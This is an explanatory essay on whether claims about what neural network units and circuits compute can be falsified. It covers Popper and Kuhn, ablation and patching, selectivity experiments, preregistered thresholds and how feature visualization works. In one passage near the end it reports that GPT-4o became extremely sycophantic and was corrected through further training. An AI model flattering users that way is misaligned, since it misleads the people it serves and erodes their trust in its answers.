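# Falsifiability of claims about what neural network components compute, and the scientific standing of feature visualization

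## Neurons, features, circuits and the standard of falsifiability

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the program performs its task well. Since no human chooses the weights, researchers have to study the finished network to learn how it works, and this field of research is called interpretability. Its findings include claims such as "this neuron detects curves" or "these parts of the network find the name to repeat", which resemble biological claims about what a cell or an organ does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: researchers take the network apart, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test the hypotheses. "This neuron detects curves" is a hypothesis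 from the second step, and it is not fully settled what would count as failing the test in the third.

### Units, layers and circuits

Early researchers usually studied InceptionV1, an image classifier built at Google in 2014. It takes a photograph and outputs a score for each of about a thousand categories, including many dog breeds. According to Distill, an online machine-learning journal, the network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time.

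The neurons stand in layers. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the numbers that earlier layers produced. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and puts out the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each set of weights therefore produces a map, with high numbers where the patch of image matches the weights and low numbers or zeros elsewhere. Researchers call whatever produces such a map a "neuron", "channel" or "unit", and "unit" is the most general term. The activation of a unit or a whole layer is its value on a given input.

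One unit in a layer labelled mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, responds to cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced this response to units in the preceding layers that respond to wheels and to windows. The weights from those units are arranged so that windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom raise the car unit's activation. This is a small circuit, meaning a subgraph of features and the weighted connections between them that carries out a particular computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that later researchers extended the word to cover connections between larger components of language models, such as attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

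A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, in this case the presence of a car. That part can be a single unit or a combination of units. For example, a layer might have only two units, whose activations on some photograph are 2 and 1. One can read either activation alone or compute a weighted sum of the two, such as 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The pair of weights (0.6, 0.8) is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the sum measures how far the activations extend in that direction. Each single unit also corresponds to a direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Olah and colleagues hold that features correspond to directions, which are often, but not always, individual units.

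More recent definitions are stricter. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the network does with that concept. A candidate can meet one condition but not the other. For example, an activation might track cars perfectly while nothing later in the network uses it. The survey treats the idea that features are linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has known exceptions.

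### Units with several meanings

Naming what units detect is complicated because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. The InceptionV1 unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, because an image they optimized to excite the unit contains whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings.

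The car unit offers a clue to how polysemantic units arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of units that respond mainly to dogs, rather than forming another, perhaps better, car unit as one would expect. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. Their explanation is that it lets the network use fewer units, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same place. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so there is room for many features to share units in this way.

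*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network had to store five artificial features in two dimensions, and the experimenters varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were sparse (each absent from most inputs), the network stored more of them than it had dimensions. The paper also reports that units with one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. Superposition is the favoured explanation for polysemantic units, but Barez and colleagues point out that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that such units can also arise in networks with enough units to give each feature its own. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too, so studying heads instead of units does not avoid the problem.

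A sentence like "4e:55 detects cat faces" can mean that cat faces excite the unit, which is true, or that nothing else does, which is false because a photograph of a car also excites it. People who use such sentences do not always specify which they mean.

Besides observing what excites a unit, researchers can intervene in the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then labels photographs of cars just as well as before, the component was not necessary for that task. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, an experimenter runs the network on a photograph of a car and on one of a dog, then reruns it on the dog with the car unit's activation copied from the car run, and measures how far the output moves towards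 "car". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes both techniques as turning a hypothesis about a component into an experiment whose result applies to the range of inputs tested. Patching has become a central tool of the field, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) is one of several recent works on its limits.

### What a claim has to forbid

The idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation comes from *Science*, a lecture by the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) that looked back on Vienna in 1919. Popper's friends there admired the theories of Freud and Adler because every case seemed to confirm them. Adler's theory, for example, attributed feelings of inferiority both to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and to a man who risks his life to save the child. Popper came to regard this as the weakness of such theories. Einstein's theory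 of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs showing no shift would have refuted it.

Popper's criterion is that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation, so that making the observation would show the claim to be false. A claim that fits every possible outcome can't be used to predict which one will occur. Popper also allowed for degrees of falsifiability, and held that a theory is better the more it rules out.

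A falsifiable claim about the car unit is that, in photographs the network has never processed before, the unit's activation rises above half its usual maximum only where there is a car. A strong response to a sofa would count against this claim. The claim that the unit "contributes to the network's understanding of vehicles" is unfalsifiable, because no activation that anyone could record would count against it. If the unit responds to a car, that is its contribution. If it stays at zero for a car, it may handle some other aspect of vehicles. If it responds to a sofa, it may help the network distinguish vehicles from other things. The claim may still be true, and it may be a good place to start.

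Popper insisted that whoever tests a theory specify beforehand which observations would refute it, since people who decide afterwards tend to find that their theory has survived. In practice, one conflicting result does not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates the logic, in which a single genuine counter-instance refutes a universal statement, from the method, in which observers make errors and have to decide whether the counter-instance is genuine. Measurement error is an unusually small problem in the study of neural networks, because researchers can read any activation exactly and repeat the run as often as they like. But they can still disagree about what an input shows. If a neuron is labelled a car detector, they may dispute whether a toy car, a tractor or the chrome on a motorcycle counts as a car. A researcher who is free to settle such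 cases after seeing the activations can rescue almost any label.

Popper thought untestable ideas could have value, and he was sure that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. But he objected that their followers mistook repeated confirmations for a test.

### A third standard for interpretability

*Zoom In*, written by six researchers then at OpenAI, appeared in Distill in March 2020. It makes three claims that it calls speculative: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Near the end, it discusses how to judge such work.

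In the account of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, a young science goes through a period before it has a paradigm, a shared stock of model solutions that show its members what good work looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says that in this stage competing schools use different procedures and theories and spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. Olah and colleagues found that this description fit interpretability strikingly well, since the field had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods, or how to evaluate results. They quote the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

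Researchers from deep learning had already proposed judging interpretability methods by benchmarks that score how effective they are, while those with a background in human-computer interaction preferred user studies, which test the methods with people. Olah and colleagues add a third option, drawn from natural science, in which researchers study a trained network empirically, much as a biologist studies an organism, and hold their claims about that network to the standard of falsifiability.

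The third proposal evaluates whether claims are true, whereas benchmarks and user studies evaluate whether a method is useful. A useful method can rest on false claims. For example, a set of pictures might help people guess a classifier's mistakes even if every label on the pictures were wrong. Olah and colleagues suspect that the field drifted towards measuring usefulness because truth was so hard to establish. A whole network is so complicated that it is difficult to make robust claims about it, or even to formalize what the interesting claims would be. It is hard, for instance, to specify an observation that would contradict the apparently empirical claim that "InceptionV1 recognises dogs by their shape".

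Olah and colleagues address this by narrowing the object of study to circuits. They write that claims about circuits are "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited. For example, suppose an experimenter swaps the car unit's weights so that it favours wheels at the top of the patch and windows at the bottom. If the account of the circuit is right, ordinary cars should excite the unit much less than before, and pictures with wheels above windows should excite it more. If neither happens, the account is wrong. Olah and colleagues add that, for small enough circuits, such questions become a matter of mathematical reasoning.

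That last remark is correct, but only about the arithmetic. Given the activations in one layer, the formula for a unit's output determines its activation in the next, so no experiment is needed to check the calculation. The calculation does not show that the units feeding the car unit respond to wheels. That is a claim about photographs, open to all the doubts about labels and polysemantic units described above, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the units in a circuit had been wrongly labelled.

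Olah and colleagues themselves acknowledge another limitation, which is that rigour narrows the scope of their claims. Statements about circuits are much smaller than statements about what the whole model does. In 2020 they expressed the hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break the large statements down into small ones, in which case circuits might serve as "a kind of epistemic foundation" for the field.

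The essay uses Kuhn to diagnose the field's problem and Popper's standard of falsifiability, without citing him, to address it. This combination is slightly odd, because Kuhn denied that working scientists try to refute their guiding theories. But he thought they do test their solutions to individual puzzles, so the combination makes sense if one separates puzzle-solutions from guiding commitments. "This unit responds to windows above wheels" is a puzzle-solution, and a photograph can refute it. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" looks more like a commitment that guides researchers' choice of puzzles, and they will not drop it because of a few units they cannot interpret.

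The field still has no agreed standard, but calls for one have grown. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims fall short. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines under which claims made without the required checks would be labeled "largely uncertain".

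*Zoom In* ends by reporting a sense of "some anxiety" among interpretability researchers that outsiders do not take them seriously and find the work too qualitative to be science. It argues in reply that the discovery of cells under the microscope was also a qualitative result. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, went further and warned that summary statistics can mislead a young field because they look respectable even though nobody yet knows which numbers mean what they seem to mean.

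Much of the worry about falsifiability concerns the images produced by feature visualization, the technique that *Zoom In* relies on throughout. The technique uses optimization to produce an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents it as a way to find out what the parts of a network detect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which argues for numerical thresholds fixed before the analysis, dismisses criteria based on such images as "not falsifiable". This raises two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether anyone can test a claim about what a unit or a circuit computes in a way that the claim could fail. The second is whether the images deserve the suspicion.

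## What makes a claim about a component testable

Most short labels, like "4e:55 detects cat faces", have more than one meaning, and whether the claim can be falsified depends on which one the writer intends. The writer may mean only that photographs of cat faces excite the neuron. A reader may take the label to mean that the network needs the neuron to recognise cats, and so expect the network to stop recognising them if the neuron is deleted.

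### The claims hidden in a label

At least five claims can hide in that sentence. Each needs its own inputs, and a different observation would refute it.

| Claim | Inputs to test it on | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog heads activate the neuron | Dog heads, chosen without looking at activations | Many dog heads leave it near zero |
| Nothing else activates it | A random sample of all photographs | It responds strongly to a cat or a cushion |
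| It responds to dog heads, not to something that accompanies them | Photographs that separate the two, such as dogs with their heads out of frame | Its activation follows the fur or the collar |
| Later layers use it to recognise dogs | Any photographs, while the experimenter changes the activation | The scores for dog breeds do not move |
| The network needs it | Dog photographs, with the neuron ablated | Accuracy on dogs does not fall |

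An experimenter has to start from dog heads to find the ones the neuron misses, and from photographs in general to find false alarms. The few photographs that activate the neuron most are no substitute, because that selection leaves out every dog head the neuron missed and every weaker response to something else.

More photographs of the usual kind will not show whether the neuron responds to dog heads or to something that accompanies them. Lee and colleagues give an example from translation. Suppose that in a model's training text all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. "Doctor" and "male" then describe the neuron equally well on every training sentence. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, can distinguish the two descriptions. The distinction matters because the neuron is evidence of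 bias if it responds to "doctor", but not if it responds to a stated gender.

For the claim about later layers, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers three criteria adapted from earlier work by Harding. The first two, that activations carry information about a property and that the network uses this information, resemble the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a feature. The third is that an experimenter can use the activations to make the network misrepresent the property. In the dog example, copying the neuron's activation from a dog photograph into a run on a cat photograph should make the network more likely to classify the cat as a dog. This third test is quite demanding because almost any disturbance can lower accuracy, but few would make the network mistake cats for dogs rather than for something else,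 such as trucks.

A network can also use a neuron without depending on it. If five other neurons carry the same information, later layers may use all six and lose little information when one stops activating.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher suspects that neuron 212 of an image classifier detects dog heads (the numbers in this example are invented). Before running the network on any new photographs, the researcher writes down the threshold for counting the neuron as active (an activation above 5), the rule that wolves and foxes do not count as dogs, and the results that four experiments should produce.

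The researcher also needs a rule for interpreting the results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in a language model, set its rule before the analysis. If the whole confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lies on the predicted side of a threshold, the data corroborate the prediction. If the whole interval lies on the other side, the data falsify it, and if the interval straddles the threshold, the result is inconclusive. The study's main result was the opposite of its prediction.

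| Prediction | Invented result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of dog heads activate the neuron | 470 of 500 (94%) | 92–96% | Corroborated |
| At least 90% of photographs that activate it show a dog head | 332 of 400 (83%) | 79–87% | Falsified |
| At most 10% of dogs with the head out of frame activate it | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3–9% | Corroborated |
| Ablating it lowers accuracy on dogs by at least 2 points | 0.3 points | 0.1–0.5 points | Falsified |

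So dog heads excite the neuron and the rest of the dog mostly does not, but other things excite it too often, and the network hardly depends on it. No one has yet tried the copying experiment, which would test whether later layers use it. Sample size also affects the verdict. If the researcher had checked only 40 activating photographs and found dog heads in 33, nearly the same percentage, the interval would have run from about 71% to 94% and the verdict would have been "inconclusive".

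Now suppose that 51 of the 68 false alarms turn out to be wolves and foxes. Changing the label from "dog" to "dog-like animal" would raise the score to 383 of 400, or 96%, and the claim would pass. The revised label may well be right, but the researcher got it from these photographs and has to collect new ones to test it.

The 83% also depends on the collection of photographs. If dog heads appear in a tenth of them, and the neuron responds to 94% of dog heads and 2.1% of everything else, about 83% of its responses are to dog heads. If dog heads appear in only one photograph in a hundred, the figure for the same neuron drops to 31%. A claim that gives a threshold but not the inputs is therefore incomplete.

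### From "very weak" to "strong" hypotheses

Many claims are too vague to quantify. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) thought the field relied too much on intuition, partly because of the allure of visualization. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* shows how to improve a vague claim in four steps, using the example of feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to some features than to others.

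The "very weak" version is that such neurons "are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". Nobody can test this, because "foundation" is too vague to rule anything out.

The "weak" version of the hypothesis adds a falsifiable prediction that researchers should find feature-selective neurons if feature selectivity is important. This is still a poor test, because a few neurons will look selective by chance and the hypothesis gives no baseline for how many to expect. Selective neurons could also exist without being important.

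The "average" version is that if selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This version adds a causal claim, an experiment and a measurable outcome.

The "strong" version predicts where ablation will do damage and how much. Ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and should reduce it more the more selective the neurons are. This version can also be tested against a rival account, in which the network relies on features spread across neurons. If that account is right, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons. Running both experiments would show which account does better, whereas the "average" version provides no rival account to test against.

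Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version also separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems doubtful, because both experiments remove activity, and they concede in the same paper that ablating single neurons cannot show that selectivity is sufficient. The comparison also needs a control they do not mention, the removal of random directions of similar size, because removing a direction spread over many neurons may disturb the layer more than silencing one neuron does, whatever the direction represents. The strong version also needs a numerical definition of "proportional".

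### Do networks need selective units?

The "average" hypothesis had already run into trouble when Leavitt and Morcos wrote it down. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had tested whether a unit's class selectivity predicts how much a network depends on it. They computed each unit's average activation for every class of image and then an index:

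selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for its top class and 2 for the rest scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though early layers accounted for most of this effect. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much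 larger set of photographs, highly selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that most excites a single unit, may mislead.

This is good evidence against a general rule, but weaker evidence about labels such as "curve detector" or "dog heads". Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features, and a unit that responds to curves in every class would score near zero on their index. Measuring damage over all classes can also hide an effect. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe a follow-up in which Zhou and colleagues found that ablating class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, while gains on other classes often cancelled the loss. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit responded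 to most.

In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a language model on tens of millions of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron, now well known as the "sentiment neuron", that strongly predicted whether a review was favourable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from the model's neurons. On a standard set of film-review sentences, a classifier reached 91.8% accuracy using all the neurons, 91.9% without the sentiment neuron, and 88.5% with that neuron alone. They also tested 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most predicted sentiment more accurately than the sentiment neuron.

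A single neuron that classifies 88.5% of cases correctly clearly carries information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that the classifier doesn't need this neuron, but they trained a new classifier after each deletion, and it could learn to predict sentiment from the remaining neurons. Their result therefore leaves open whether the language model itself relied on the neuron when predicting text. Testing that would require ablating the neuron in the frozen model and measuring how the model's predictions change.

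They also examined what the neurons tracked as a group. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence, the full classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 52%, which showed that the neurons were partly tracking the sentiment of the last word rather than that of the whole text.

Later work favours the competitor in the "strong" hypothesis. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of sentiment in a range of models, and that intervening on this direction changes their behaviour. Such a direction can remain after any one neuron is removed.

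Ablation has a further limit. It removes a unit from a network whose training took the unit's presence for granted, so it can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training itself. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss, and they added a term to it:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training penalizes selective units when α is negative and rewards them when α is positive. They applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier, on a reduced version of ImageNet. At α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and declined as selectivity fell further. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2% in accuracy.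 Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every setting they tried, to about 25% in ResNet18 at α = 5.

Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, which the penalty did not apply to. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching each layer for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty did not simply move selectivity into combinations, although some may have survived there in the layers near the output.

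These experiments refute the claim that image classifiers have to develop strongly class-selective units to be accurate. They do not refute a claim about neuron 212 in an ordinarily trained network, since one network can depend on a part that another does without. Whether a network needs class-selective units also depends on the stage of training and the purpose. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data. It also cites a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool them), while less selectivity made them more robust to natural corruptions of the image.

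### When a prediction fails

Suppose the researcher ablates neuron 212 by setting its activation to zero, and accuracy on dogs stays the same. This appears to refute the claim that the network needs the neuron, but defenders of the claim can reply that other neurons took over, that zero was the wrong value to use, or that accuracy is too coarse a measure.

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Every experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of the theory, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) gives an example from astronomy. The outer stars of galaxies move faster than the visible matter would allow, and physicists can blame either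 the law of gravity or the assumption that they have counted all the matter. The article also repeats Duhem's point that nobody can be sure of having listed every assumption.

The replies in defense of neuron 212's label have some merit. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, points out that an ablation without effect can mean that the network spreads the representation over many units, not that the representation is absent. The value at which units are fixed also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, the value they used for their main experiments. The results of Zhou and colleagues show that a poorly chosen measure can hide an ablation's effect. But a researcher who picks among these replies after the experiment can use them to rescue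 any label, as with disputes over what counts as a car.

The remedy is to decide in advance which failures count against the claim and which count against the experiment. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive in a language model's training, publicly recorded its measures, thresholds and predicted directions before the relevant data existed or anyone had read them. It allows three verdicts: pass, fail and "unscoreable". A result is unscoreable if the intervention or the measuring instrument fails a validity check, and that verdict is never later changed to a pass or a fail. For neuron 212, a suitable check might be that ablation leaves accuracy on buildings and vehicles intact. If that accuracy collapsed, the ablation would have damaged something else, and the experiment could not test the claim about dogs.

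Sometimes there is no single correct way to run the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that researchers run every combination of choices that a competent analyst could defend, and report the share that lead to the same claim. With two ablation values, three measures and four sets of photographs, there are 24 combinations. If 18 of them lead to the claim "the network needs neuron 212", the share is 0.75. A tolerance of 0.1 would require a share of at least 0.9, so the claim would not qualify. Researchers then don't have to agree on which analysis is right, but they still have to decide which ones are defensible.

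### Four numerical bars

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* is an ambitious attempt to work this way, and it shows that fixing thresholds is not enough. Its author, Jordan McCann, studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only about 104,000 weights. The network reads sequences of brackets and reports how deeply they nest and whether they match. McCann wanted to compare it with a specification, a full account of what each part does, and set four bars before the analysis:

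| What the bar compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of specification and network (divergence between their probabilities) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights of specification and network (largest average squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured losses from ablating a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

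The specification met three of the four criteria, but McCann acknowledges that it could hardly have failed those three. The original plan was to write the specification by hand as a program, but McCann instead used the trained network itself, with its weights tidied and labelled. The difference in weights was therefore zero by construction.

The two correlations have a similar history. The first method for predicting the effect of patching a component extrapolated from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Over five training runs, its predictions had correlations with the measured effects of between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann blamed the method rather than the specification, probably correctly, because gradients become small and noisy once training has converged. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, but the predictions from that method must mathematically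 equal the measured effect of ablation, apart from rounding, so the specification could not fail the new test. This is an example of the Duhem-Quine problem.

The comparison of outputs could fail, and it did, with a divergence 1.74 times the threshold. McCann reported the failure, traced most of it to the network's estimate of nesting depth, and kept the threshold unchanged. McCann also built a decoy by corrupting the part of the network that reports depth, and the decoy's divergence was nearly a thousand times as large. Trying a test on an account known to be false is an easy way to check whether the test can detect errors.

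The other thresholds became real tests when McCann used the labelled network to predict the behaviour of four more networks, trained from different starting points. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, and the weights differed by over 250 times the permitted amount, though three of the four networks still passed on outputs. These failures led McCann to the paper's main hypothesis, that such networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation.

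### Rival standards

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. In their account, an explanation belongs to the field only if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to real entities inside the network, traces causes step by step, and yields testable predictions. An unfalsifiable explanation of a neuron therefore falls outside the field under their definition.

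Falsifiability does not help to choose between two explanations that have both survived their tests, which can happen because, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports, many incompatible explanations can fit the same network. For such choices, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn to explanatory virtues, properties that they take to be signs of truth. Simplicity is one. Others are unification, which means accounting for many observations together, and fruitfulness, which means success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made. They also take from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and express it with a score:

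score = log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. "Dog heads, and wolves, and one kind of cushion" fits the observed photographs better than "dog heads", but each exception adds complexity, and an exception that covers a single photograph usually adds too much complexity to justify the better fit. The score therefore penalizes the kind of rescue that the Duhem-Quine problem permits. It depends on how one measures complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an open question. It is also unclear why a trained network should tend to have mechanisms that are short to describe in human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate existing methods, and find that work on circuits does well on falsifiability but badly on unification, since researchers mostly explain one circuit at a time.

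An engineer might object that falsifiability is the wrong standard, because a prediction can be falsifiable, survive testing, and still be useless. "Neuron 212 responds more to dogs than to cars" could easily have been false, but knowing that it is true does not help anyone find or repair a fault in the network. On this view, researchers should judge an interpretation by what it lets people do, such as predicting a failure on unfamiliar inputs or removing an unwanted behaviour without damaging others.

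The demand has some merit, because practical successes are scarce in AI safety, where people have most hoped for them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against most of its critics but concedes that it has not come close to making AI safer. Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part.

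A method can be useful even if it rests on false claims, so its success is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would have made it fail. If silencing neuron 212 stops a classifier from recognising dogs but leaves its other abilities intact, the result is useful and also supports the claim that the neuron is necessary for recognising dogs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical utility as one kind of fruitfulness, so it is a reason to prefer an explanation, but the explanation still has to be tested.

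Lee and colleagues give a practical use for each of their three requirements. Engineers need falsifiable claims to repair a known fault, reproducible claims to detect bad reasoning behind acceptable outputs, and predictive claims to anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three requirements. Maps of a model's attention meet none. They rate probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from activations, as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. These ratings are brief judgements in a position paper, not measurements, and a defender of any of the methods could dispute them.

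Their complaints about causal claims are more specific. Intervening on a supposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, the same intervention works on some inputs and not on similar ones, and several different features can appear to control one behaviour. In one case they cite, researchers used a model's activations on chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalize when the model read ordinary web text.

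## How feature visualization works and why it is called unscientific

Feature visualization, or activation maximization, keeps a network's weights fixed, unlike training, and adjusts an image to increase a chosen unit's activation.

### From noise to a picture

The procedure usually starts from random noise. A researcher runs the network on the noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation. For every pixel, the gradient gives the direction and the amount by which the activation would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The researcher then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

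new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit's activation is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The gradient is always (0.6, 0.8), so without some limit the pixels would grow brighter forever. To prevent this, the researcher rescales the image after each step to keep its length, √(x₁² + x₂²), at 1. The starting image (1, 0) gives an activation of 0.6. A step of size 0.5 leads to (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to about (0.96, 0.29) and gives 0.81. The next round gives (0.88, 0.48) and 0.91. The image approaches (0.6, 0.8), which matches the unit's weights and gives an activation of 1, the maximum for an image of that length.

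Units in later layers have no such simple solution, and the search can stop at an image that no small change improves, even if a very different image would excite the unit more. Worse, people often can't interpret the result. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image optimized for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured noise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to the steps at which a network shrinks its maps, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but says that nobody fully understands the problem.

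Researchers therefore reward images for looking natural as well as for exciting the unit. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal as

x* = the image x that maximizes: activation(x) − λ · R(x)

R is the regularizer, a measure of how unnatural an image is, such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels. The number λ sets how heavily R counts against the image. Suppose a noisy image gives an activation of 10 and has a roughness of 8, while a smooth one gives 7 and has a roughness of 2. With λ = 0 the noisy image scores higher, 10 against 7, and with λ = 1 the smooth image does, 5 against 2. The smooth image scores higher whenever λ is above 0.5, and the network does not determine whether the researcher chooses a value above or below that.

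Instead of a penalty, or in addition to one, researchers can transform the image at every step or restrict the search to certain kinds of images. Each choice changes the picture in its own way:

| Choice | Effect on the picture | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Fine noise that excites the unit strongly | People cannot read it |
| Penalty on roughness, or a slight blur at each step | Smoother areas and less noise | Genuine edges fade as well |
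| Random shifts, rotations and changes of size at each step | Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions disappear, and shapes become clearer | Someone has to choose the transformations, and deeper networks need more of them |
| Search only among the outputs of an image generator | Almost photographic objects | Nobody can tell what came from the unit and what from the generator |

### From 2009 to 2023

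The technique goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which applied it to small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural photographs. As in the two-pixel example, the only constraint was a fixed length for the image. Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine different random images for each unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units. The patterns could have activated every unit equally, but each one mostly activated the unit it came from.

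By 2017 the networks were much larger and the procedure longer. *Feature Visualization* represents an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, so fine noise builds up more slowly. Most of its pictures took 2,560 steps. At each step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

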